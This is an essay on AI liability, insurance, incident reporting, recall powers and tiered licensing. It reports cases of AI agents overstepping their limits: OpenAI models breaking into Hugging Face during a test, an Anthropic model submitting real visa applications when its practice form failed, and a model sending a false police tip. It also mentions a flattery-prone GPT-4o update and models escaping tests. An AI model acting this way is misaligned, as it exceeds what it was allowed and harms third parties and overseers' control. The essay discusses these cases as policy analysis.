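Insurers with permission to use an AI exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that a lawyer and one of the exclusions' drafters did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market that was split and still mostly silent on AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading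 through general and professional liability policies. Allen's fear that insurers could in effect prohibit businesses from using AI therefore looks premature, though exclusions are clearly becoming more common.

Leading developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, less than a single nuclear site carries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

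A few specialists do sell AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million per customer. The developer in the earlier example would need 1,600 policies of that size. Munich Re and a customer agree on an accuracy level for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system falls below it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Like the fuel-tank insurers, these insurers tie cover to something they can check. They can do this because they mostly insure ordinary errors, which happen often enough to measure.

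Larger risks are difficult to price partly because losses vary so much. An invented answer from a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written search summaries. The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, which gives insurers some data, but the largest categories were patents, copyright and personal injuries such as invasions of privacy. Insurers can learn almost nothing from copyright cases about how likely a model is to help someone make a virus.

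Insurers also worry about many customers suffering a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten, costing $100 million, and a reserve of $200 million will almost certainly be enough. If the losses would instead all come at once, from a fault in a model that all 1,000 businesses use, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, 50 times its reserve.

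Two American insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that such concerns were exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never had to cover anything close to $80 billion for one company.

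### A safe harbour in exchange for certification

Lawmakers can also reward good conduct, and the most debated reward is a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets a stated condition. California's SB 813 began as a very generous one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) examined a version that would have let a private body chosen by the attorney general certify an AI model or application. While the certificate lasted, nobody could have won damages for injuries or property damage that the system caused, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

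The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious problems with certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and the certifier would at worst lose its status. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for business. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. It later funded Allen's report, which recommends licensing certifiers.

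The bill lost nearly all of its reward before becoming law. In April 2025 its author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. In July 2026 another amendment made an audit only one relevant fact in a lawsuit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

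That is hardly a reward, given that the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state has until 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify. Companies don't have to use an auditor, and an auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law may still help by identifying competent auditors, but a developer that wants legal protection will get little from it.

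Other states offer more. Connecticut will license up to five verification bodies in a pilot starting in July 2027 and give their findings defined weight in court. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in early August, would presume that a verified company was not liable. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid serious risks found later. A victim injured by the company's ordinary carelessness would almost always lose.

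Even complete immunity would be a weak incentive to prevent the largest harms. In the earlier example, the uninsured developer's expected liability is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. If certification required the $300 million precaution, the developer would lose money by getting certified, because it would not have paid for most of the harm anyway. A safe harbour is more attractive for common, affordable harms, but ordinary liability already works tolerably well for those.

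The SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects makers of approved anti-terrorism products, is a better model because it preserves some compensation. It limits the makers' liability to the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry. An AI version could limit a certified developer's liability to a large insured sum, so that victims would not be left with nothing if the certifier was wrong.

### Other rewards, and charges on risk

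American drug law provides a well-studied example of a reward for safety testing. Companies used to test few medicines on children, so doctors often had to guess the dose. Since 1997, a company that does the paediatric studies the FDA requests has received six extra months without generic competition. It gets the reward even if the results are disappointing, which removes one reason to avoid the studies.

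The reward produced useful information. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 87 per cent of the drugs that earned it under the law then in force had important changes to their labels. It was also expensive for patients and insurers, who paid for it through six more months of high prices. Jennifer Li and colleagues (2007) examined nine drugs and found that the studies typically cost about $12 million, while the median company gained $134 million after costs. Results ranged from a loss of $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million, because the reward depended on a drug's sales rather than on how much children needed the information.

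A faster review could reward AI developers in a similar way. Suppose a developer takes in $55 million a day and a new model would raise its sales by a tenth. Releasing the model ten days earlier would be worth about $55 million in revenue, enough to pay for a good deal of extra testing. As with drugs, the reward would be worth most to the largest companies. It would also defeat its purpose if the regulator saved time by examining the model less thoroughly. It would be better to give priority to developers that submit complete test results early, because this makes the review quicker.

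Governments can also favour certified systems when they buy AI. This needs no new regulator, and private customers may come to rely on the same certificate. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to create purchasing standards for automated decision systems, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he expected delays and higher costs. Government purchasing has little influence over a developer that sells mostly to consumers, and none over a model that a company uses only internally.

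Another possible reward is lighter inspection for firms with a good record. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections. Participants report low injury rates, but this may be partly because safe workplaces are the most likely to apply. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that some sites had stayed in the programme after fatal accidents. A clean record is even less informative for AI, because a developer's next model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. A regulator could reasonably inspect a proven developer's paperwork less often, but should keep testing each new model.

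Charges make risky conduct more expensive before any accident happens. In 1992 Sweden began charging large boilers for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted, and returned the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produced, so cleaner plants gained at the expense of dirtier ones. Over the next 15 years, emissions per unit of energy fell by about half. The charge worked because a meter in the chimney could measure the pollution. The closest equivalent in AI is training compute, but a charge on it would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one.

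A government could instead estimate the risk and charge the developer for it. In the example, a charge of $800 million without the precaution and $400 million with it would have the same effect on the developer as insurance. The charge could cover harms that no insurer would accept, but officials would have less reason than an insurer to get the price right, and companies would lobby to lower it.

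American banks pay the government to insure their customers' deposits, and since 1993 riskier banks have been supposed to pay more. But Congress restricted the charges when the insurance fund looked healthy, and from 1996 to 2006 more than 90% of banks paid nothing. In 2009, after a wave of bank failures, the fund's balance fell below zero.

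## Supervision after release, recall and withdrawal

Insurers and regulators can only price or punish faults that somebody has noticed, and many faults appear only after release. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of including no cases (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If a million people then take the medicine, about 100 will suffer liver failure, and it may take years for anyone to connect the cases.

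### Drugs on the market

American doctors and patients may report suspected side effects to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. If a side effect is serious and missing from the label, the manufacturer has 15 days to report it. The FDA gets roughly two million reports a year, but most side effects are never reported to any regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from several countries and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported.

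Voluntary reports work best for rare and striking illnesses. A doctor will suspect a new drug if a healthy 30-year-old taking it has liver failure, but is less likely to suspect it if a 65-year-old has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common at that age. This is partly why the painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale from 1999 to 2004, during which about 20 million Americans took it. The decisive evidence that it caused heart attacks came from a controlled trial that its maker, Merck, was running to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

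An earlier trial had pointed to the danger in 2000, but the warning did not reach the label until 2002, partly because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order label changes and follow-up studies.

Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert, typically 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the drugs were withdrawn, so supervision after approval mostly changes how doctors use a drug.

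If regulators took that long to find faults in an AI model, its developer would have replaced it several times by then. But the developer of a hosted model can record every request and answer and search millions of them in a day, whereas a drug company never sees most of its patients.

### Near misses and groundings in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

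The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

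*AI incident reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the claim that this scheme drastically reduced deaths in American aviation. The effect is hard to establish because aircraft, training and navigation were improving at the same time. But the scheme clearly gets people to describe mistakes that accident investigators would otherwise not have heard about.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type or change how it is flown, usually by a set deadline. The agency issues several hundred a year, and most let the aircraft keep flying while owners do the work. It can also ground a fleet quickly. In January 2024, a day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection.

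Regulators can be wrong to choose a milder measure than withdrawal. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews new instructions. It then estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

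AI regulators need a similar range of powers. An authority that can only shut a model down will hesitate to act on moderate faults. It would be more likely to act if it could, for example, order a developer to turn off a model's access to email within 24 hours.

### Approving changes in advance

An airworthiness directive can cover thousands of aircraft because they share a design that rarely changes. AI software changes much more often, and American law now partly accommodates this for medical devices. Under a provision from December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended updates, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release any update that follows the plan without applying again. An update that goes beyond the plan, such as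 one for a different disease, generally needs a new application.

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. After each update, the program must find at least 94 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, without raising more false alarms. Its success rate on images from any one kind of machine may not fall by more than three percentage points.

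| Machine | Collapsed lungs in test set | Found by approved version | Found by update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 300 | 282 (94%) | 292 (97%) |
| Portable | 100 | 94 (94%) | 88 (88%) |
| Total | 400 | 376 (94%) | 380 (95%) |

The update is better overall, but the manufacturer can't release it because it does worse on portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use to limit its updates, so a plan would have to limit its dangerous abilities and protect its safeguards. For Heron 3, the invented model in the sample register entry, a plan might let Larkfield retrain it to correct errors or change its tone, provided its scores on biological, cyberattack and self-copying tests stay within two points of the approved version's. Larkfield might also have to repeat those tests before letting the model reason for longer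 on each answer, and show that hired attackers get past the new version's safeguards no more often than before.

Such a plan would cover much less of Heron 3's behavior than the X-ray plan covers of its program's. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained.

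Frequent updates also give faults many chances to slip through. If Larkfield updates Heron 3 every three weeks, it will release about 17 versions a year. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests with a serious fault, the chance of at least one such release in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%

A plan for a model like this should therefore require the developer to release each update to a small share of users first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

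### What AI developers must report

Only two of the four main reporting regimes for frontier models, California's and the European Union's, were in force in early December 2026. The table's state entries come mostly from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 |
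| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | State AI oversight office | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2029 |
| EU | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular summary required |

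All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then alert the police or another suitable authority.

The states define a "critical safety incident" in similar terms. According to National Law Review, California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign spy agency could steal a developer's best model without the theft being a reportable incident under this law.

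The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Most leading developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which signatories must submit a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

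California's incident report form need only cover the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office must review only the developers' reports. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says New York does too, though KPMG's comparison, which relies on an earlier bill, lists no such exemption.

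Keeping reports confidential encourages candour, but it could leave each state with only some of the information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### What the reports have shown so far

The public has learned almost nothing from these official reports, because California's first summary is not due until 1 January 2027. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that recent incidents became public through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and developers' own announcements.

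The Hugging Face breach was the clearest test of California's law, and state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an outside investigation and don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

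Anthropic made its own disclosures in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

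That delay exposes a weakness in the deadlines, which put no pressure on developers to look for incidents. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's text of the law. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A law could require developers to keep their agents' activity logs for a set period and search them regularly.

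The thresholds also exclude most of the useful evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, as aviation does. US agencies took a similar approach in October in voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, as well as near misses. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, though they hurt nobody and would probably fall outside California's definition.

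A candid report may also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for early reporting. Aviation's safe harbours mostly protect individuals, so excusing a company from all penalties would be far more generous. A narrower protection would keep the report itself out of court but let victims prove the same facts from other evidence. Similarly, American courts hearing a damages suit over an air crash may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can admit its investigators' factual findings.

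### Calling a model back

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies prepare verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. New York's governor has also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

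Switching off a model doesn't undo its work. If it has written faulty code for 10,000 businesses, the code stays in their software until someone finds and removes it.

Some customers, such as banks that don't want their data to leave the building, run a private copy of an AI system on their own machines. If the developer withdraws the system, its contract can require these customers to stop using the copy and delete it, but the developer may have no way to check that they have. Car recalls suggest that many users will not respond promptly, since American owners typically leave about a quarter or more of recalled cars unrepaired. A technical limit is more reliable than a written notice. If the software needs a new digital key every 30 days, the copy will stop working within a month of the developer's decision to withdraw it, unless the customer finds a way to remove the check.

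Nobody can recall an open-weight model. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about a week. Copies continued to circulate after Meta asked websites to remove them. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can warn users and publish a corrected version, and large hosting companies can stop offering the old one, but none of this stops a person who wants to use the faulty version. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should extend beyond frontier models, citing a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread.

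### How much proof to ask for before release

A regulator should want more proof when a model is hard to recall, and a made-up example shows how much more. Suppose a serious fault would cause $10 million of harm a week and take eight weeks to discover. After discovery, a hosted model would stop almost at once and customers' copies would stop about four weeks later, while people would use open-weight copies for three years in all. For each case, the last column gives the chance of such a fault that would make the expected harm $4 million.

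| How people get the model | Weeks of harm | Total harm | Highest acceptable chance of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | 8 | $80 million | 5% |
| Customer's copy with a 30-day key | 12 | $120 million | 3.3% |
| Open weights | 156 | $1,560 million | 0.26% |

On these figures, the developer of an open-weight model would have to show that a serious fault was about 20 times less likely. If monitoring found the fault in four weeks instead of eight, a regulator could raise the chance it accepts for the hosted model to 10 per cent, but the open-weight figure would not change.

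The example leaves out the benefits of open weights, including independent research, and assumes that the harm would not happen anyway. If similar models are already available for download, refusing one more may prevent little of that harm.

A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, so that common faults appear while the developer can still withdraw it. This test would be incomplete because people who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, which users of the hosted version normally can't do. Examiners would also need to retrain a copy and test what it could do.

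### How to recognise failed supervision

A regulator that receives very few incident reports should first check whether its own rules are the reason. California's governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If the state's first summary lists only one or two incidents, the most likely explanations are a high reporting threshold or poor detection. Officials could determine which by checking a random sample of developers' logs, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. A rise in reports during the first years would probably be a good sign.

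The office that receives California's AI reports also reviews the state's response to disasters such as fires and oil spills. An analysis by the California Legislature found 23 of those reviews unfinished, some dating back to 2017. The office told LAist that the scale and complexity of the reviews affect how long they take. An AI incident report is much shorter than a disaster review, but a similar backlog would make it useless because the model would be obsolete before anyone learned from it. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September, less than four months before its law takes effect.

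Penalties also lose their effect when regulators never impose them. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish results, normally within a year, with fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to do so. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for only 41 per cent of them and had reported none for 36 per cent. The government had not fined anyone, although all the information needed to identify the offenders was on a public website.

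California may soon face a similar choice. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the attorney general found that OpenAI had broken the law but took no action against it, other developers would have less reason to publish unfavourable assessments.

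## Comparing the instruments and combining them

A legislator combining registers, licences, certificates and liability has to decide how much to rely on each. Much of that decision is whether to set rules before harm happens or let victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that bear on this choice.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

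Shavell's first factor is who knows more about the risk. If a firm knows better than the regulator how dangerous its activity is and what precautions cost, liability lets it use that knowledge, while a regulator's rule may be too strict or too lax. If the regulator knows more, perhaps because it has paid for research that no single firm would fund, it should set the rule.

The next two factors are whether the firm can pay and whether anyone would sue it. A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, like the $20 billion developer in the insurance example, has too little reason to be careful. The same is true if victims are unlikely to sue because they don't know what hurt them or each lost only a little. Rules made in advance apply whether or not victims sue.

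The last factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while inspectors have to check careful firms as well as careless ones.

| Factor | Software that ranks job applicants | Frontier model that could aid a large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The employer and the software vendor | The developer knows the model; governments know more about weapons and attackers |
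| Can the firm pay? | Usually | Not for the worst harms |
| Would victims sue? | Seldom, since few know why they were rejected | Probably, but they might struggle to prove the model's part in the attack |
| Administrative cost of advance rules | High, with thousands of employers to check | Low compared with the possible harm, since there are few developers |

For the hiring tool, three of the four factors favour liability, but getting a case to court is difficult. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes what an American applicant must prove. The applicant must first show that the tool rejects one group disproportionately. If the employer answers that the tool serves a legitimate purpose, the applicant must then prove that a less discriminatory method would serve that purpose as well. This is very hard without the software and data, which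 the vendor protects as trade secrets. A compulsory audit moves some of this work to the employer. Liability supported by notices and audits is therefore the sensible combination, since licensing every hiring tool would cost far more and add little.

For the frontier model, the deciding factor is that the developer could not pay for the harm the model might cause, so some rule in advance is necessary. But the developer knows its own model best, so the rule should require evidence of safety and leave the design to the developer.

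Most regimes will need both liability and regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) shows that neither alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and some firms escape paying for harm. Using both is generally better. The compulsory standard can then be somewhat lower than under regulation alone, because liability gives firms with unusually high risks a reason to exceed it.

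### How an instrument can miss its target

Shavell assumes that an authority can write and enforce any rule it decides to adopt. Guha and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argue that each may fail to reduce the harm it is meant to address, or may make that harm worse.

Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got worrying answers. Guha and colleagues found broadly similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that checking the laboratories that make DNA to order might prevent more harm than registering language models, since an attacker needs the materials wherever the advice came from.

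Disclosure can fail because the people disclosing don't know which systems they have. A 2020 executive order told US agencies to list their uses of AI. At best, half of the agencies with demonstrable uses published a list, and the border agency at first left out its face recognition. Disclosure can also backfire. In several experiments, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it.

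Registration gives firms a reason to stay just below the threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell outside the rule. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model so that it does not meet the criteria for registration. But hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, so even a simple filing requirement can improve conduct.

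Licensing requires a standard, which is hard to write for a model with no particular task. The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each had a defined medical purpose. Stanford HAI's policy brief *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) warned that a licensing regime would take months or years to set up and might obstruct safety research by people with few resources.

Audits can bring two aims of regulation into conflict. A privacy rule may require a company to collect as little personal data as possible, but an auditor who doesn't know applicants' race can hardly check whether a tool treats races differently. Guha and colleagues want legislators to settle such conflicts rather than leave them to auditors or standards bodies.

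These are good reasons to design rules carefully, but weaker reasons to delay them, and some have weakened over time. Guha and colleagues worried that a register would be overwhelmed by the number of models, because the website Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000. Compute thresholds have avoided this so far, because few models exceed them. They also call the destruction of humanity a speculative risk. It still is, but OpenAI's models have since broken into another company during a test, so concern about what models might do on their own no longer rests only on thought experiments.

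Guha and colleagues recommended starting with incident reports, which need little expertise to collect. California and the EU now require them. But even a simple instrument can fail if legislators define it badly, and California's reporting threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach.

The shortage of government experts has barely eased, and the politics have become harder. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

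### An experiment on a simulated market

Governments can't compare different AI laws under identical conditions, so some researchers use simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* models six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a media outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. The decisions of the developers, regulator and funders are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

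The main experiment concerned secret tests, which examiners often favour because developers can't train their models on the questions. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each test and how well the model served the customers who needed that ability. Making all 13 tests secret narrowed the gap on 10 and widened it on three, including one for clinical reasoning. That test mainly measured medical knowledge, but general reasoning counted for more in the secret version, and the simulated developers were better at that. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors. A certifier that keeps its questions secret should therefore check that they still measure the same thing.

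A much smaller experiment let developers pay the evaluator for extra attempts and publish only the best score. This would inflate scores in reality too. The best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above a model's true level, so if the standard deviation is two points, a developer gains about three points without improving the model. The gap between scores and usefulness widened in both runs that used language models. But market concentration fell in those two runs and rose in the 30 that used fixed rules, so the experiment can't show how such payments affect competition.

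The simulation could also compare independent evaluation, compulsory disclosure, liability and information sharing, but the researchers have not yet run those comparisons. The results would still be weak evidence for a legislator. The researchers decided by hand which abilities each test measures and what customers want. If they counted only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 tests would switch between narrowing and widening. In the simulation, no company enters or leaves the market, and no authority can refuse a release. The paper says that the simulation "predicts no real market". It is useful for finding side effects that a legislator might overlook, but it can't show whether a licence would work better than a liability rule.

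### When reviewing every model pays

A simple sum is more useful for that choice because anyone can see and change its assumptions. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, and two of them would each cause $10 billion of harm. An authority reviews all 100 before release. The review and the delay cost $25 million a model, or $2.5 billion in total. The authority also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the 98 safe models. Each mistake costs $500 million in lost benefits, which adds $2.45 billion. The full cost is $4.95 billion, and the harm at stake is $20 billion:

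$4.95 billion ÷ $20 billion ≈ 25%

Review is therefore worthwhile only if it catches at least about a quarter of the dangerous models, which means one every two years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of review | Harm at stake | Share of dangerous models it must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.95 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
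| Review and delay cost $100 million a model | $12.45 billion | $20 billion | 62% |
| 10% of safe models wrongly blocked | $7.4 billion | $20 billion | 37% |
| Only one dangerous model a year | $4.98 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| Each dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm | $4.95 billion | $2 billion | Review can't pay |
| Each dangerous model causes $100 billion of harm | $4.95 billion | $200 billion | 2.5% |

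The size of the harm changes the answer most, and it is also the figure experts know least about. Two people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions about licensing if one expects harms of $1 billion and the other expects $100 billion.

Wrongful refusals cost almost as much as all the reviews combined. Economists have made a similar complaint about drug approval. If a fast appeal reversed half of the refusals before they did damage, the authority would need to catch only 19 per cent of the dangerous models.

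The sum leaves out several effects. Developers who expect a review may fix their models beforehand, which makes review more valuable. Blocking a model achieves less if people can download a similar one from abroad. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for $10 billion of harm, so the threat of liability might already make it careful, and review would add less. The same developer could pay for only half of a $100 billion harm, so review would add much more.

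### Matching the rules to the risk

Reviewing all 100 models equally wastes effort when most are harmless. The FDA avoids this with medical devices. Manufacturers must register, list their devices, and report deaths and serious injuries. The law requires little more than this for a tongue depressor, but a pacemaker also needs approval before anyone may sell it.

An AI authority could use a register as a cheap first check. Suppose this check costs $1 million a model and selects 20 of the 100 models for full review, including both dangerous ones. The first check then costs $100 million, the 20 reviews cost $500 million, and wrongly blocking 5 per cent of the 18 safe models reviewed costs $450 million. The total is $1.05 billion, about a fifth of the cost of reviewing every model. If full review catches half of the dangerous models reviewed, the yearly gain after costs rises from $5.05 billion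 to $8.95 billion.

But if the first check misses one of the two dangerous models, the gain falls to about $3.9 billion, and the authority would have done better to review all 100. In this example, the check must send at least 61 per cent of dangerous models on to full review to be worth using. A check based on training compute alone may not reach that share, because it misses distilled models.

Random checks on the other models would help less than random checks on factory smoke did in Gujarat, where false readings were common. If one of the 80 models that the authority did not select is dangerous, reviewing five at random each year would include it about once in 16 years. Incident reports and tips from employees are more likely to reveal it.

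A tiered AI law might therefore have three levels:

- Developers register every model above 10²⁵ operations, and any smaller model that the authority designates.
- Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations also pay for outside audits of their security and testing.
- A model of any size needs a licence before wide internal use or release if tests show that it could materially help with a biological attack or a major cyberattack.

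A developer above the audit threshold that has not run those tests should also need a licence, so that it can't avoid the top tier by skipping them. The authority should be able to move a model down a tier when new evidence shows it is less dangerous than it seemed.

### A ladder of sanctions

Tiers depend on how dangerous a model is, but the authority also has to decide how to treat a developer that breaks the rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and impose increasingly severe sanctions only if the firm doesn't cooperate. Their example runs from a warning letter through civil and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures.

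Most cases should end with the mildest enforcement measures, such as persuasion, which saves money and keeps firms willing to share information. Persuasion works partly because firms know the regulator can impose much harsher penalties. But a regulator whose only sanction is revoking a licence will rarely use it, and firms will soon learn that they are unlikely to face it.

The United States has few AI sanctions between the mildest and the most severe. California can seek $1 million for a violation, which a large developer would barely notice, while the Commerce Department's letter in June took Anthropic's best models off the market. Useful intermediate sanctions would include an audit at the developer's expense, a limit on the number of users, and fines that rise with revenue.

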